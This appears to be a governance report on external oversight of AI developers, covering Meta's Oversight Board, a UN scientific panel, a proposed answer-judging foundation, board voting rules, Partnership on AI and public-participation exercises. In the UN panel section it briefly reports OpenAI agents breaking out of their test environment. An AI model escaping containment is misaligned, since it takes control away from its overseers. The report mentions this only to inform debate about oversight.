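Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and report that Meta adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Both are Board members, the figures are the Board's own, and "in part" could mean anything from near-complete adoption to a token change. Compliance with the binding decisions is easier to verify because anyone can check whether a post is still up. The decisions are also expensive. The initial endowment alone comes to $650,000 per decision if divided by 200, although it also paid for the recommendations.

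The Board's narrow remit limits what these decisions achieve, because it can bind Meta on individual posts but not on the rules that apply to billions of them. In May 2021 it upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that the suspension could not be open-ended. The company then set a two-year term itself. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but could not block the changes.

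A developer could copy this arrangement fairly directly for appeals by users whose accounts it had closed. The arrangement is harder to apply to training and releasing a model. Meta can restore a post a month late, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, once it has published them. A board would therefore have to rule before release, and Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months.

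Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless urge AI companies to set up boards that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. They want irrevocable funding, members from around the world, fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for cause. The company should have to respond publicly to advice as well as to binding decisions, and the board should judge it by standards that the company cannot rewrite for convenience. They find that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short of these criteria. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, but the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that few outsiders understand.

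Their advice on funding needs an addition, because the Oversight Board depends on top-ups. A developer could commit in advance to a funding formula, such as a fixed share of revenue for ten years. The standard they chose, human rights law, gives a board plenty of guidance on privacy or censorship, but very little on how much hacking skill a model may have before its developer should withhold it.

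### An international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, describes four institutions that governments might create. The first, a commission, would build expert agreement about risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The second, a governance organisation, would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The third would widen access to AI, and the fourth would pool resources for safety research. Only the governance organisation would have an oversight role. In a 2023 paper for the United Nations University, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis argue for a UN role in governing foundation models.

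The UN has since created something close to the commission. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other stakeholders meet. The United States, home to most frontier developers, voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel published its first thematic brief that September, on the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. Few national bodies could give this warning with the same authority, but the panel cannot order developers to hand over their logs or do anything else.

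Support for a stronger body is growing, but its supporters want different things. Stan notes that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency. According to The National, Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory coalition of the willing. Hassabis would start with an American body and let others build on it, while China has called for an organisation open to all countries. ITPro questions why companies elsewhere would submit to an American standards body when the only inducement is access to the American market.

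Other countries could use the same inducement. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in an article summarised by PYMNTS, suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. An international body could then set the tests, and each country would enforce them in its own market. This looks more achievable than a treaty signed by both the United States and China, but it would work only if the countries all kept to these conditions when a developer threatened to withhold its newest model.

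An oversight body created by treaty would get its power from governments, which would probably want to keep the votes. The International Labour Organization also gives votes to employers and workers, but its founders wrote those votes into its constitution in 1919, and few later organisations have done the same. Civil society groups that want more than observer status would have to win it while governments were still negotiating the treaty.

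An international body could also work with licensed verifiers instead of replacing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the UN panel's list of options includes "regulatory markets", in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise. If countries agreed on what a licence required, they could accept evaluations carried out in other countries.

### A foundation that only judges answers

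The smallest design, proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, needs no treaty, statute or endowment. They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no to a decision, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An independent foundation would publish the answers and rule on whether each one included a named person, a date, a number, and either a way to stop that somebody has used or tested, or an honest statement that nobody has.

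A developer that replied "our safety committee reviews every release" would fail on all four. It would pass if it named the executive who could halt a release, gave the date she received that power, reported that she had changed three of 40 decisions, and admitted that nobody had ever tested a full halt. Passing would show that outsiders could check the developer's account of its controls, but not that the controls worked. The foundation would not inspect models or certify anyone as safe.

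The foundation's only power would be publicity. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that says publicly whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes on it. The government can ignore the council, but everyone can see when it does. The foundation would print each developer's response unchanged beside the judgement and keep a register of developers that had not answered. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline and updates every six months. The foundation would close if no developer or investment fund took part within two years.

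The proposed term sheet would give the foundation five to seven named members. Each would serve a three-year term, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. They would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No developer or fund under assessment could have a seat. A levy on participating developers and investors would pay for the work. No contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of the funding, so the foundation would need at least five contributors before it could start.

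Finding a member from institutional investment may be difficult because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, the largest funds own shares in nearly every large company, though a retired fund manager might be suitable. There is also no seat for people affected by AI, although a patients' group might ask more searching questions about a hospital's use of a model than an investor would. The foundation would also need somebody else to confirm that a stop had worked, perhaps an embedded evaluator who had watched the test.

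The foundation does not exist yet. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they too could gain from their proposal. But the four requirements are public, and a journalist could already apply them to a developer's statements. The case for a foundation is that it would still be applying them two years later.

### Non-commercial and multi-stakeholder in fact

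| Design | What it does | Who governs it | What it can compel | Progress by December 2026 | Non-commercial? | Multi-stakeholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVOs | Evaluate AI systems in particular uses | A public or non-profit designating body | Evidence, if a law empowers an arbitrator | Laws in California and Connecticut; most supporting bodies missing | Partly: IVOs may be businesses | Only if the designating body's board is |
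| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; no leaders announced | No powers announced | Planned | Yes, if it copies FINRA | Not as reported |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Rules on posts and advises on policy | Its members and the trustees | Restoring or removing a post | More than 200 decisions | Yes | No: members sit as individuals |
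| UN panel and dialogue | Assess evidence and host discussion | The General Assembly | Nothing | Both established; first thematic brief published | Yes | In discussion, not in decisions |
| Rosenbacke foundation | Would judge developers' answers | Five to seven named members | Nothing | Term sheet | Yes | Partly: several professions, no affected people |

An institution's non-commercial status is easy to arrange and does little to show who controls it. The Standards Authority could be a non-profit and still be effectively controlled by three of the companies it sets standards for. Shared decision-making is much rarer. The Oversight Board's members come from many countries and professions, but no outside group chose them or can recall them. The UN dialogue includes the widest range of parties but decides the least.

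Founders can combine the designs, and which one they should start with depends on their legal and political support. A coalition with no legal backing could set up the foundation immediately, add a seat for a community body, and put its questions to the Standards Authority as well as to developers. Campaigners with a sympathetic legislature would do better to seek seats on a designating body, which sets the terms for every IVO under it but does not rule on individual releases.

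## Deciding who has a seat and how votes are counted

The power of a seat on a designating body, or on any other board, depends on which groups have seats, who picks the people to fill them, whether those people advise or decide, and how many votes a decision needs. A bad choice on one of these can cancel good choices on the others. For example, communities gain little influence from having five seats if the companies pick who sits in them.

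### Which groups count

*The Last Vote*, by Sahoo and Chhawacharia, lists seven kinds of contributor who could hold seats, but its two versions of the list differ. The main text includes international partners. The appendix, which gives each group a say in how to weigh risks, replaces them with regulators. This may be a mistake, but it leaves out the group most likely to speak for users outside the developer's own country.

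Founders with few seats to give out are tempted to have civil society and affected communities share them, which usually leaves the seats with established charities. A digital-rights charity has lawyers who can read a long technical report within days, while a tenants' association whose members keep failing an automated screening knows the harm first-hand but probably has no staff. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies. Among those that disclosed who made their decisions, 98 per cent had both industry and civil society on the main decision-making body, but only 13 per cent had anyone from the affected populations. The simplest remedy is to reserve some seats that only community bodies can fill.

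"Industry" also covers organisations with different interests. A hospital that rents a model wants to hear about its faults, which the developer may prefer to keep quiet. If developers take all the industry seats, the board loses a likely vote for disclosure. Firms that sell evaluations have technical knowledge, like researchers, but their customers are developers, so it is safer to count them as industry.

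### Who picks the people

The company being overseen can pick the members, as Meta partly did when it set up its Oversight Board. An existing board can pick its own successors, which keeps out unqualified people but also people the current members dislike. A public authority can appoint them, as the European Commission does for the advisory forum under the EU's AI Act. Or each stakeholder group can choose its own members. In the International Labour Organization, governments formally nominate the workers' delegates, but they have to agree on the names with the country's most representative unions.

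Letting groups choose their own representatives works well for unions, which have membership lists and can hold a ballot. It works badly for people whom an AI system has wrongly refused a benefit, since they do not know one another and may not know that a model was involved. Sahoo and Chhawacharia leave this problem open. In the meantime, founders could ask several community bodies to nominate candidates jointly, let those bodies recall a member who stops representing them, and deny the companies any veto over nominations. This would still favour people who are already organised, but members would depend on the community bodies rather than the companies for their seats.

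### A voice without a vote

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, between September 2024 and July 2025, is the largest attempt so far to involve outsiders in writing rules for foundation models. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, admitted nearly a thousand participants to a plenary and four working groups. It appointed independent experts as chairs, and they wrote the drafts. Participants commented on the text but did not vote on it. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

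The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, belonged to the plenary and three of the working groups. It objected strongly to the third draft, which by its account made it optional for developers to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and required them to disclose little more than contact details. CAIDP wanted the chairs to replace wording that encouraged signatories to act with wording that committed them to do so. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later approved the code, as Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) records. Under the final version, signatories are to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess.

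One participant's complaint about one draft cannot show how much influence civil society had overall, and votes might not have helped. Anyone with relevant expertise could apply to join the thousand-member plenary, so a well-funded company could have recruited enough allies to outvote everybody else. Requiring the chairs to publish why they rejected each group's main objections would have been more useful.

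Advisory seats can also go unfilled because the body has not been set up. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but in April 2026 Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other organisations were still asking the AI Office to set up the advisory forum and explain when it would do so (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*).

### Letting the risk decide

*The Last Vote* sets out three tiers that give outsiders more say over riskier systems. Outsiders comment on low-risk uses, deliberate on medium-risk uses in panels and workshops, and share in binding decisions on high-risk uses, with vetoes and a right of appeal.

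Matching stakeholders' involvement to a product's risk level is a sensible way to ration their time. A patients' group with two staff cannot attend a hearing on every chatbot, and should not have to. But a developer that wants to avoid a binding vote has a strong reason to seek a lower risk tier for its product, so the scheme depends on a sound method for assigning risk levels.

The method is a score between 0 and 1, which Sahoo and Chhawacharia call the Incident Severity Score. In its simplest form it combines four ratings: impact (how much harm), exploitability (how easily someone could misuse the system), replicability (how readily the harm could spread) and exposure (how many people it could reach). Each rating also runs from 0 to 1. Stakeholders choose weights that add up to 1, and the score is the weighted average:

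Score = (w₁ × impact) + (w₂ × exploitability) + (w₃ × replicability) + (w₄ × exposure)

Above 0.6, a committee with members from several groups can demand an impact assessment with 15 to 30 days of consultation, or order design changes. Above 0.8, it can temporarily suspend deployment.

The choice of weights can determine what the committee can order, even when members agree on every rating. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone rates a chatbot that answers city residents' questions about how to vote at 0.9 for impact, 0.3 for exploitability, 0.6 for replicability and 0.5 for exposure. Industry members put 60 per cent of the weight on exploitability, 20 per cent on replicability and 10 per cent on each of the others. Their score is 0.44, and the committee can order nothing. Community members put 70 per cent on impact and 10 per cent on each of the others. Their score is 0.77, and the committee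 can have the chatbot redesigned.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose a formula for combining the groups' preferences that gives a group more influence if it has more expertise or if the system affects it more directly. The factor for direct impact runs from 0.8 to 2.0 and is highest for affected communities. Because the formula is exponential, a group with the highest factor would have about 3.3 times the influence of a group with the lowest, if both had an impact rating of 1 and were otherwise identical. They do not explain who would rate the groups, although the raters would in effect decide how much each group's vote counts.

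Their rule for deadlock is bolder. When the groups' weights differ too widely, they must explain their reasons in rounds of deliberation and look at how other weights would change the score. If they still cannot agree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. Under this rule, a developer would gain little by sponsoring a friendly community group, since a more cautious group would override it, but a competitor could gain by sponsoring an alarmed group. It is also unclear what "most protective" means when communities want opposite things. For example, patients who have a doctor and patients who don't might disagree about whether a model should refuse more medical questions.

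The veto gives affected communities a right to a second hearing, not the power to block a system. According to the appendix on enforcement, they can petition for an independent review. The committee must then reconsider, and the deployer must prove that it has reduced the risk. This right is valuable, but the committee can still let the system go ahead if it has not changed its mind.

The tiers are also hard to apply to foundation models, because they apply to uses and one model has thousands of uses. If the riskiest use sets the tier, nearly every release by a frontier developer needs a binding vote, but if each use gets its own tier, nobody votes on the model itself.

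Nobody has yet tried the scheme. Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to test the score on past cases, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in elections, but report no results. Founders could keep the tiers without the formula by letting any constituency move a case up a tier and requiring every constituency to agree before a case moves down. They might allow only a fixed number of upward moves a year to keep the number of binding votes manageable.

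### What majority a decision needs

Once a group can vote, its power depends on how votes are counted. A hypothetical board has 15 members, all of whom vote, with five seats for industry, five for civil society and communities, and five for researchers.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass a motion | Votes needed to block it | Industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | Needs three allies to pass or block a motion |
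| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | Needs five allies to pass a motion, one to block it |
| Three votes from each group | At least 9 | 3 from the same group | Can block a motion alone, even if two of its members disagree |

A simple majority gives the least protection to a group that the others want to ignore. If industry and three researchers agree, they can pass a motion that every community member opposes. A two-thirds rule makes that harder but does not prevent it, because industry and all five researchers together have the ten votes needed. Only requiring three votes from each group guarantees that the communities cannot be overridden. It gives industry the same guarantee, so a motion supported by all ten members from outside industry and two from industry would fail despite having 12 votes.

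Whether this veto is dangerous depends on what happens when a motion fails. If the board has to vote before it can order an extra test of a new model, three industry members can block the test, and the developer can release the model without it. If the charter instead requires the test unless the board votes to waive it, industry needs three votes from civil society and communities, and three from researchers, to avoid the test. Under the same voting rule, deadlock then leaves the test in place. The drawback is that tests are hard to drop, so the board will accumulate some that no longer measure anything useful. Each test should therefore expire after a few years unless the board renews it by a simple majority.

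Founders can set different voting rules for different decisions. Requiring every group's approval suits decisions that could destroy a group's position, such as changing the charter or the allocation of seats. A simple majority suits the decision to investigate, because a needless investigation does less harm than a missed one. An even lower threshold would let any five members open an inquiry, so the communities could start one without anyone else's permission.

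Absences can upset this balance of votes. Community members are the most likely to miss a meeting because of work shifts or childcare. If four of them are away, 11 members remain and six votes are a majority, so industry needs one ally instead of three. The board can guard against this by requiring at least three members of every group to be present for a vote, though a group could then stall a decision by not attending. Holding a second meeting under the ordinary quorum would limit the delay.

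The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, has used group voting since the 1990s. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the voting weight, divided equally between members from richer and poorer countries, and a motion needs a majority in every chamber. The weighting stops a group from gaining power by signing up more members. If the richer-country half of the economic chamber had 200 companies and the poorer-country half of the social chamber had 50 organisations, each organisation's vote would be worth four times as much as a company's.

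That solves packing, and an AI body with open membership should copy it. But it does not ensure that companies obey the rules the chambers agree on. Greenpeace International let its membership lapse in 2018 because it had concluded that certification was not protecting forests consistently. Timber companies choose and pay the firms that certify them, and the general assembly's voting system does not stop those firms' auditors from overlooking violations.

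### Equal seats at the Partnership on AI

AI has its own long-running trial of equal representation, the Partnership on AI. Its bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. The first full board had six non-profit directors and six from Apple and the founding companies. Non-profits working on privacy and human rights joined the Partnership in 2017, as Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* reported. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*.

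Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, left that month after a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it said it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted things the Partnership would not endorse, including an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

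The Partnership's own rules suggest part of the reason why civil society's role shrank while its share of the membership grew. Directors approve the general strategy but may not determine the substance or outcome of a project. This stops Microsoft or Amazon from softening an inconvenient recommendation, but it also stops the non-profit directors, who hold half the board, from toughening one. Companies do not have to follow the Partnership's recommendations either, so civil society had equal power over an organisation with very little power over its members.

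The letter is weaker evidence that the companies dominated the discussions. Some of the companies taking part sold facial recognition, and no voting rule would have made them agree to a ban. Two other rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and Article 19, were still partners in 2025. Access Now did not give up on shared forums altogether, since it signed the letter asking for the EU's advisory forum, which has a basis in law.

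The Partnership on AI later announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that it planned to expand its board to 18 directors over three years. It also guaranteed the balance between companies and public-benefit organisations, and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. At the end of 2025, the board included directors from Microsoft, Apple, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, as well as from universities, foundations and rights groups, but none from a trade union or a patients' group.

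Leibowicz (2025) gives the best inside view in *Regulating Reality*, which examines two Partnership projects on synthetic media (realistic images, video and sound that AI has made or altered). One project helped to govern a Facebook competition for software that detects deepfakes. The other produced voluntary guidance for companies that make or distribute synthetic media. Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part (seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media) and ten government policymakers who had not.

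Participants valued the Partnership's independence, with reservations. One from civil society said the Partnership had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, yet "there's just enough distance there", because an organisation that did too much for industry would lose its purpose. Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could prepare the ground for regulation but not replace it. An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments found them ineffective at motivating any kind of action. Another participant from civil society thought technology companies were becoming less willing to make rules with outsiders.

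Leibowicz discloses that she works for the Partnership and led both projects. Most interviewees had chosen to take part, so the sample leans towards people who think such work is worthwhile. Three people are also too few to represent civil society. These biases should make the study too favourable to the Partnership, so its criticisms of voluntary rules are more convincing than its praise, particularly when they come from industry.

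The Partnership's defenders base their case on consultation before any vote. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who helped found the Partnership, argues in MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* that consulting civil society early can catch problems such as stereotyping before developers build them into a system. This is plausible but hard to check, because problems caught early leave little trace.

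Partnership on AI is now larger and less dependent on its founders. In July 2026 it said it had more than 150 partners. Companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the rest. Executives from Microsoft and later Apple had chaired the board, but in 2026 the BBC's head of research and development became chair. The Partnership is also building a public record of what organisations do to make AI trustworthy, due to open in spring 2027, with an annual assessment of the results. Organisations will document their own actions, but if the assessment names companies whose practice falls short of their promises, the Partnership will have come closer to oversight than at any time in its first ten years.

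### The record of forty older initiatives

MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation, spent a decade studying bodies like the Forest Stewardship Council. The 40 initiatives in its review covered more than 10,000 companies, mostly in farming and forestry, mining and energy, and consumer goods. Each had a governing body with several kinds of stakeholder, international standards and a way to check whether members complied. The researchers read more than 1,500 pages of rules, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings.

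*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a 2020 report by MSI Integrity, concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives had failed as a way of holding companies to account, although they were useful for learning and building trust. The initiatives left out the people whose rights were at stake, often adopted weak or narrow standards, used inadequate methods to detect abuses, and gave victims no effective remedy. The report found little evidence that they protected anyone, and their influence was waning. Because companies had kept their autonomy, an initiative could do little once its corporate members no longer wanted it to work.

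Civil society's seats did not prevent this. MSI Integrity's *1. Influence* gives reasons that would apply equally to AI: civil society groups are diverse and short of resources, they generally need corporate support to win key decisions, and procedure takes up the little time they have. On the board of 15, a two-thirds rule would create the same dependence on corporate support. Civil society, communities and researchers together have exactly the ten votes needed, so if one member votes against them or is absent, they lose unless someone from industry joins them.

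The review did not compare the industries covered by the 40 initiatives with similar industries that had none, so it cannot show that workers or villagers would have been better off without them. It also states that its broad conclusions may not fit every initiative. Only one of the 40, the Global Network Initiative, was in the technology sector, and it deals with government demands for censorship and surveillance.

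Bennett Freeman, who co-founded that initiative and helped to create or govern three others, replied in Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argues that the founders meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, rather than replace them, and that it is very hard to show which abuses an initiative has prevented. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, also welcomes the research in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* and agrees that protecting human rights takes many actors.

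Freeman, who has a stake in the answer, concedes that the lack of trade unions on the board of the Fair Labor Association, which deals with conditions in clothing factories, has undermined its credibility. He also concedes that all four of his initiatives began with too few people from the poorer countries where most of the harm occurred. Both sides agree that such bodies cannot replace regulation and have tended to leave out the people they are meant to serve. They disagree about whether a better allocation of seats and better rules can fix the model. For AI, this suggests that a board with several constituencies needs legal power behind it, because none of the voting rules above can bind a company that is free to leave.

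### Signs that a seat carries no power

A community body has its best chance to change the rules before it joins, while the founders still want its name on the announcement. It should hesitate if it finds several of these signs:

- The companies choose the community members or can reject a nominee.
- The board can vote when no community member is present.
- Members first see a proposal when the text is nearly final. One of Leibowicz's civil society interviewees wanted conversations to be "early and ongoing" for this reason.
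- The board votes on principles and strategy, while somebody else decides what to test and what to publish.
- A failed vote always leaves the company free to proceed.
- Companies can ignore a decision without giving a public reason.
- Meetings about procedure take up most of the hours that community members can spare.
- Civil society and community members have never won a vote that the companies opposed, or the board keeps no public record from which anyone could find out.

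## Involving affected communities

People contribute most to oversight when they know what a system is for. A nurse can explain which alarms her ward ignores, and a tenant can explain why a benefits form confuses people. A foundation model has many uses and affects many different groups, so organisers do not know whom to invite or what to ask them. As a result, a patients' group with a seat, a vote and even a veto can still have little to say about the model.

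In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) call the limit on what communities can change in a general model the "participatory ceiling". In their example, a high-school teacher can describe from experience the trade-offs in a tutoring tool for her own classroom. But if a developer asks her whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, she has to imagine situations in which the difference would matter. Suresh and colleagues blame the ceiling partly on developers, who answer to shareholders and often bear no liability for what customers do with a model, and partly on the aim of building one model for everybody. A change of owner would not remove the ceiling, because a university or government that built a universal model would be just as far from any particular classroom.

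*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, mostly public, civic or humanitarian. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 of them and took part in governance in 72, but they helped to train the model in only 16 and to develop it in 9. By contrast, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) concludes that experts usually keep control of defining the problem as well. The findings probably differ because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, which excludes most quick consultations.

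### A hospital that wants to transcribe appointments

Suresh and colleagues propose spreading decisions over three layers. The "foundation" is the general model. Above it, the "subfloor" consists of tools, data and rules shared by a whole field, such as medicine. A non-profit, a union or a local government would own this layer. The "surface" is one application in one place. The researchers work through hypothetical cases in clinical care, journalism and finance, each based on discussions with an expert in the field. In the clinical case, hospitals want software that transcribes appointments and drafts the doctor's notes.

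At the foundation, a patients' group could do little more than supply evidence. It might show the developer that the model makes mistakes recognising speech in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and ask for a correction. It could not decide what data the developer uses, when an update comes out or whether the model should exist at all. Suresh and colleagues want developers to stay open to such requests, but their framework gives nobody the power to enforce them.

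The same group could decide much more at the subfloor. It could collect recordings from its own community, set the terms for sharing them, and name maternal health as an area where mistakes would be especially dangerous for Black patients. Black midwives would help choose what to record and what to test. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants might contribute other accents and ask for tests on mental health. The groups would use the pooled recordings to further train a shared speech-to-text model, then audit it for both sets of risks. A single clinic would struggle to gather enough recordings of an uncommon dialect. The new model would still inherit biases from the model it was built on, and the groups could train it only if the developer allowed them to or had published the weights.

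At the surface, local patients and staff decide whether their hospital should use the software. They can refuse it, or accept it on condition that patients can switch it off and check its notes before they go into the record. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in cities has to start when a public body commissions and buys a system. The same applies to a hospital, since a panel that first meets after the hospital has signed a five-year contract can only suggest adjustments. A refusal applies only to their own hospital, and it may be hard to carry out if transcription is built into the record system the hospital already uses.

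The layers make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose the software drops the word "not" from a note about an allergy. The developer, the groups that trained the shared model and the hospital could each blame the others, and Suresh and colleagues concede that nobody has settled who should be held accountable for such harm. A volunteer group could be liable for a fault it was unable to fix, so it should get a written limit on its liability before it contributes any data.

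*Participatory AI* (2025) objects that the framework by Suresh and colleagues does not provide a comprehensive design process. The objection is fair because they do not say where one field ends and another begins, or how to divide communities among fields. An oversight body could fill part of this gap by convening the groups for one field and presenting their audit results to the developer in its own name. A developer can ignore one clinic's complaint more easily than a joint audit on behalf of several hundred hospitals that buy its model.

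### Participation inside AI companies

*Going public* (Groves, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined how commercial AI companies involve the public. Groves interviewed 12 people, mostly in 2022. Nine worked on participation in such companies, and three were outside experts who knew the industry. Together they named 19 methods, from surveys to citizens' juries and co-operatives, but the companies used them only occasionally. Consultation was the most common, usually to get a quick opinion on a product late in its development. In several cases the people consulted were specialists in law, education or health rather than members of the public, and one practitioner described bringing in such specialists under confidentiality agreements that made their work the company's property.

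The practitioners mostly believed in participation but said their workplaces made it difficult. Product teams wanted to ship on time. The staff who cared about participation often worked in a separate team and could only make recommendations. Managers saw little reason to spend money on paying and supporting participants. Several interviewees were so worried about exploiting people that they wondered whether doing nothing would be better. Companies also kept their experiments quiet for fear of criticism, so they could not learn from each other's failures.

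On foundation models, Groves calls for further research in her summary but states in her detailed findings that participation methods are "not well-suited" to them. Her twelve interviews, from around the time of ChatGPT's release, are too few and too early to support the stronger statement, although Suresh and colleagues give the same reason as her interviewees, the lack of a clear use. Companies have since tried the methods on a larger scale.

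### Public input that reached a developer

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence AI, according to The Decoder. That $1 million is one of the few published costs in this field. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise OpenAI later ran itself on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language, and they did not have to read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic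 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by having another AI model search for patterns and partly by reading the responses themselves. For example, a researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting some on principle or as impractical. It also published the participants' responses for other researchers to use.

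The input did change the rules, which is more than most consultations achieve. The 80 per cent figure deserves less weight, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the AI model that applied the Spec had learned from data on human preferences, which could have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. It also never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tried to record the values behind people's rankings as explicit criteria. These criteria help outsiders see why a crowd preferred an answer, but the developer still decides what to do about it.

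A second exercise gave people more chance to think. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people from the United States and India answered a survey and deliberated on difficult product and policy choices about how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should behave. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised the forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. It is unclear what the forum cost, or whether any of the six companies changed a product because of it.

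Even a well-run exercise can fail to have a lasting influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the result, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, the document that guides the training of its Claude models. Taking part in the 2023 vote gave nobody a right to vote on this version. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that the document makes Anthropic the final authority and leaves too little room for democratic argument.

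Samples like these also represent the public as a whole rather than the people a system affects most. If 1 per cent of a population uses a screen reader, a representative sample of 1,000 will contain about ten people who do. In the 2023 exercise, Anthropic kept the principles that most participants agreed on and dropped the contested ones. It would probably have dropped a rule that mattered greatly to ten people and puzzled the other 990.

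*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would face the same difficulty. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and governments, so no company could choose its questions. That makes it a good forum for deciding how fast AI should advance, but a few dozen patients and midwives would be better at deciding how a hospital should transcribe a Black patient's account of her pain.

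### Arnstein's ladder and participation washing

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, arranged forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to change what residents think. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, residents may hear and speak, but officials can still ignore them. Residents share or hold power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

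By this measure, OpenAI's exercise was consultation, though a careful one. A patients' panel that could stop a hospital from buying software would hold delegated power.

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation uses people's time, ideas or reputation and gives them little or no power in return. Groves traces the term to a 2020 paper by Mona Sloane and colleagues, who also apply it to cases where participants are poorly paid or given no clear instructions. One of the experts Groves interviewed had sat in meetings where those in charge treated attendance as approval. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) makes a related charge about American AI policy in general, saying that a few executives and officials are deciding it in private.

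The usual reply is that limited input still improves decisions. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose argues that the public should set priorities and experts should work out how to meet them. Rose, who worked on governance at Meta and now works at IBM, admits that companies and governments easily kept early exercises in public input away from their main decisions. His leading example is Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after the government adopted new digital tools for consulting citizens. But Taiwan also changed its government in those years and handled the start of the Covid-19 pandemic unusually well, and higher trust does not show that decisions improved.

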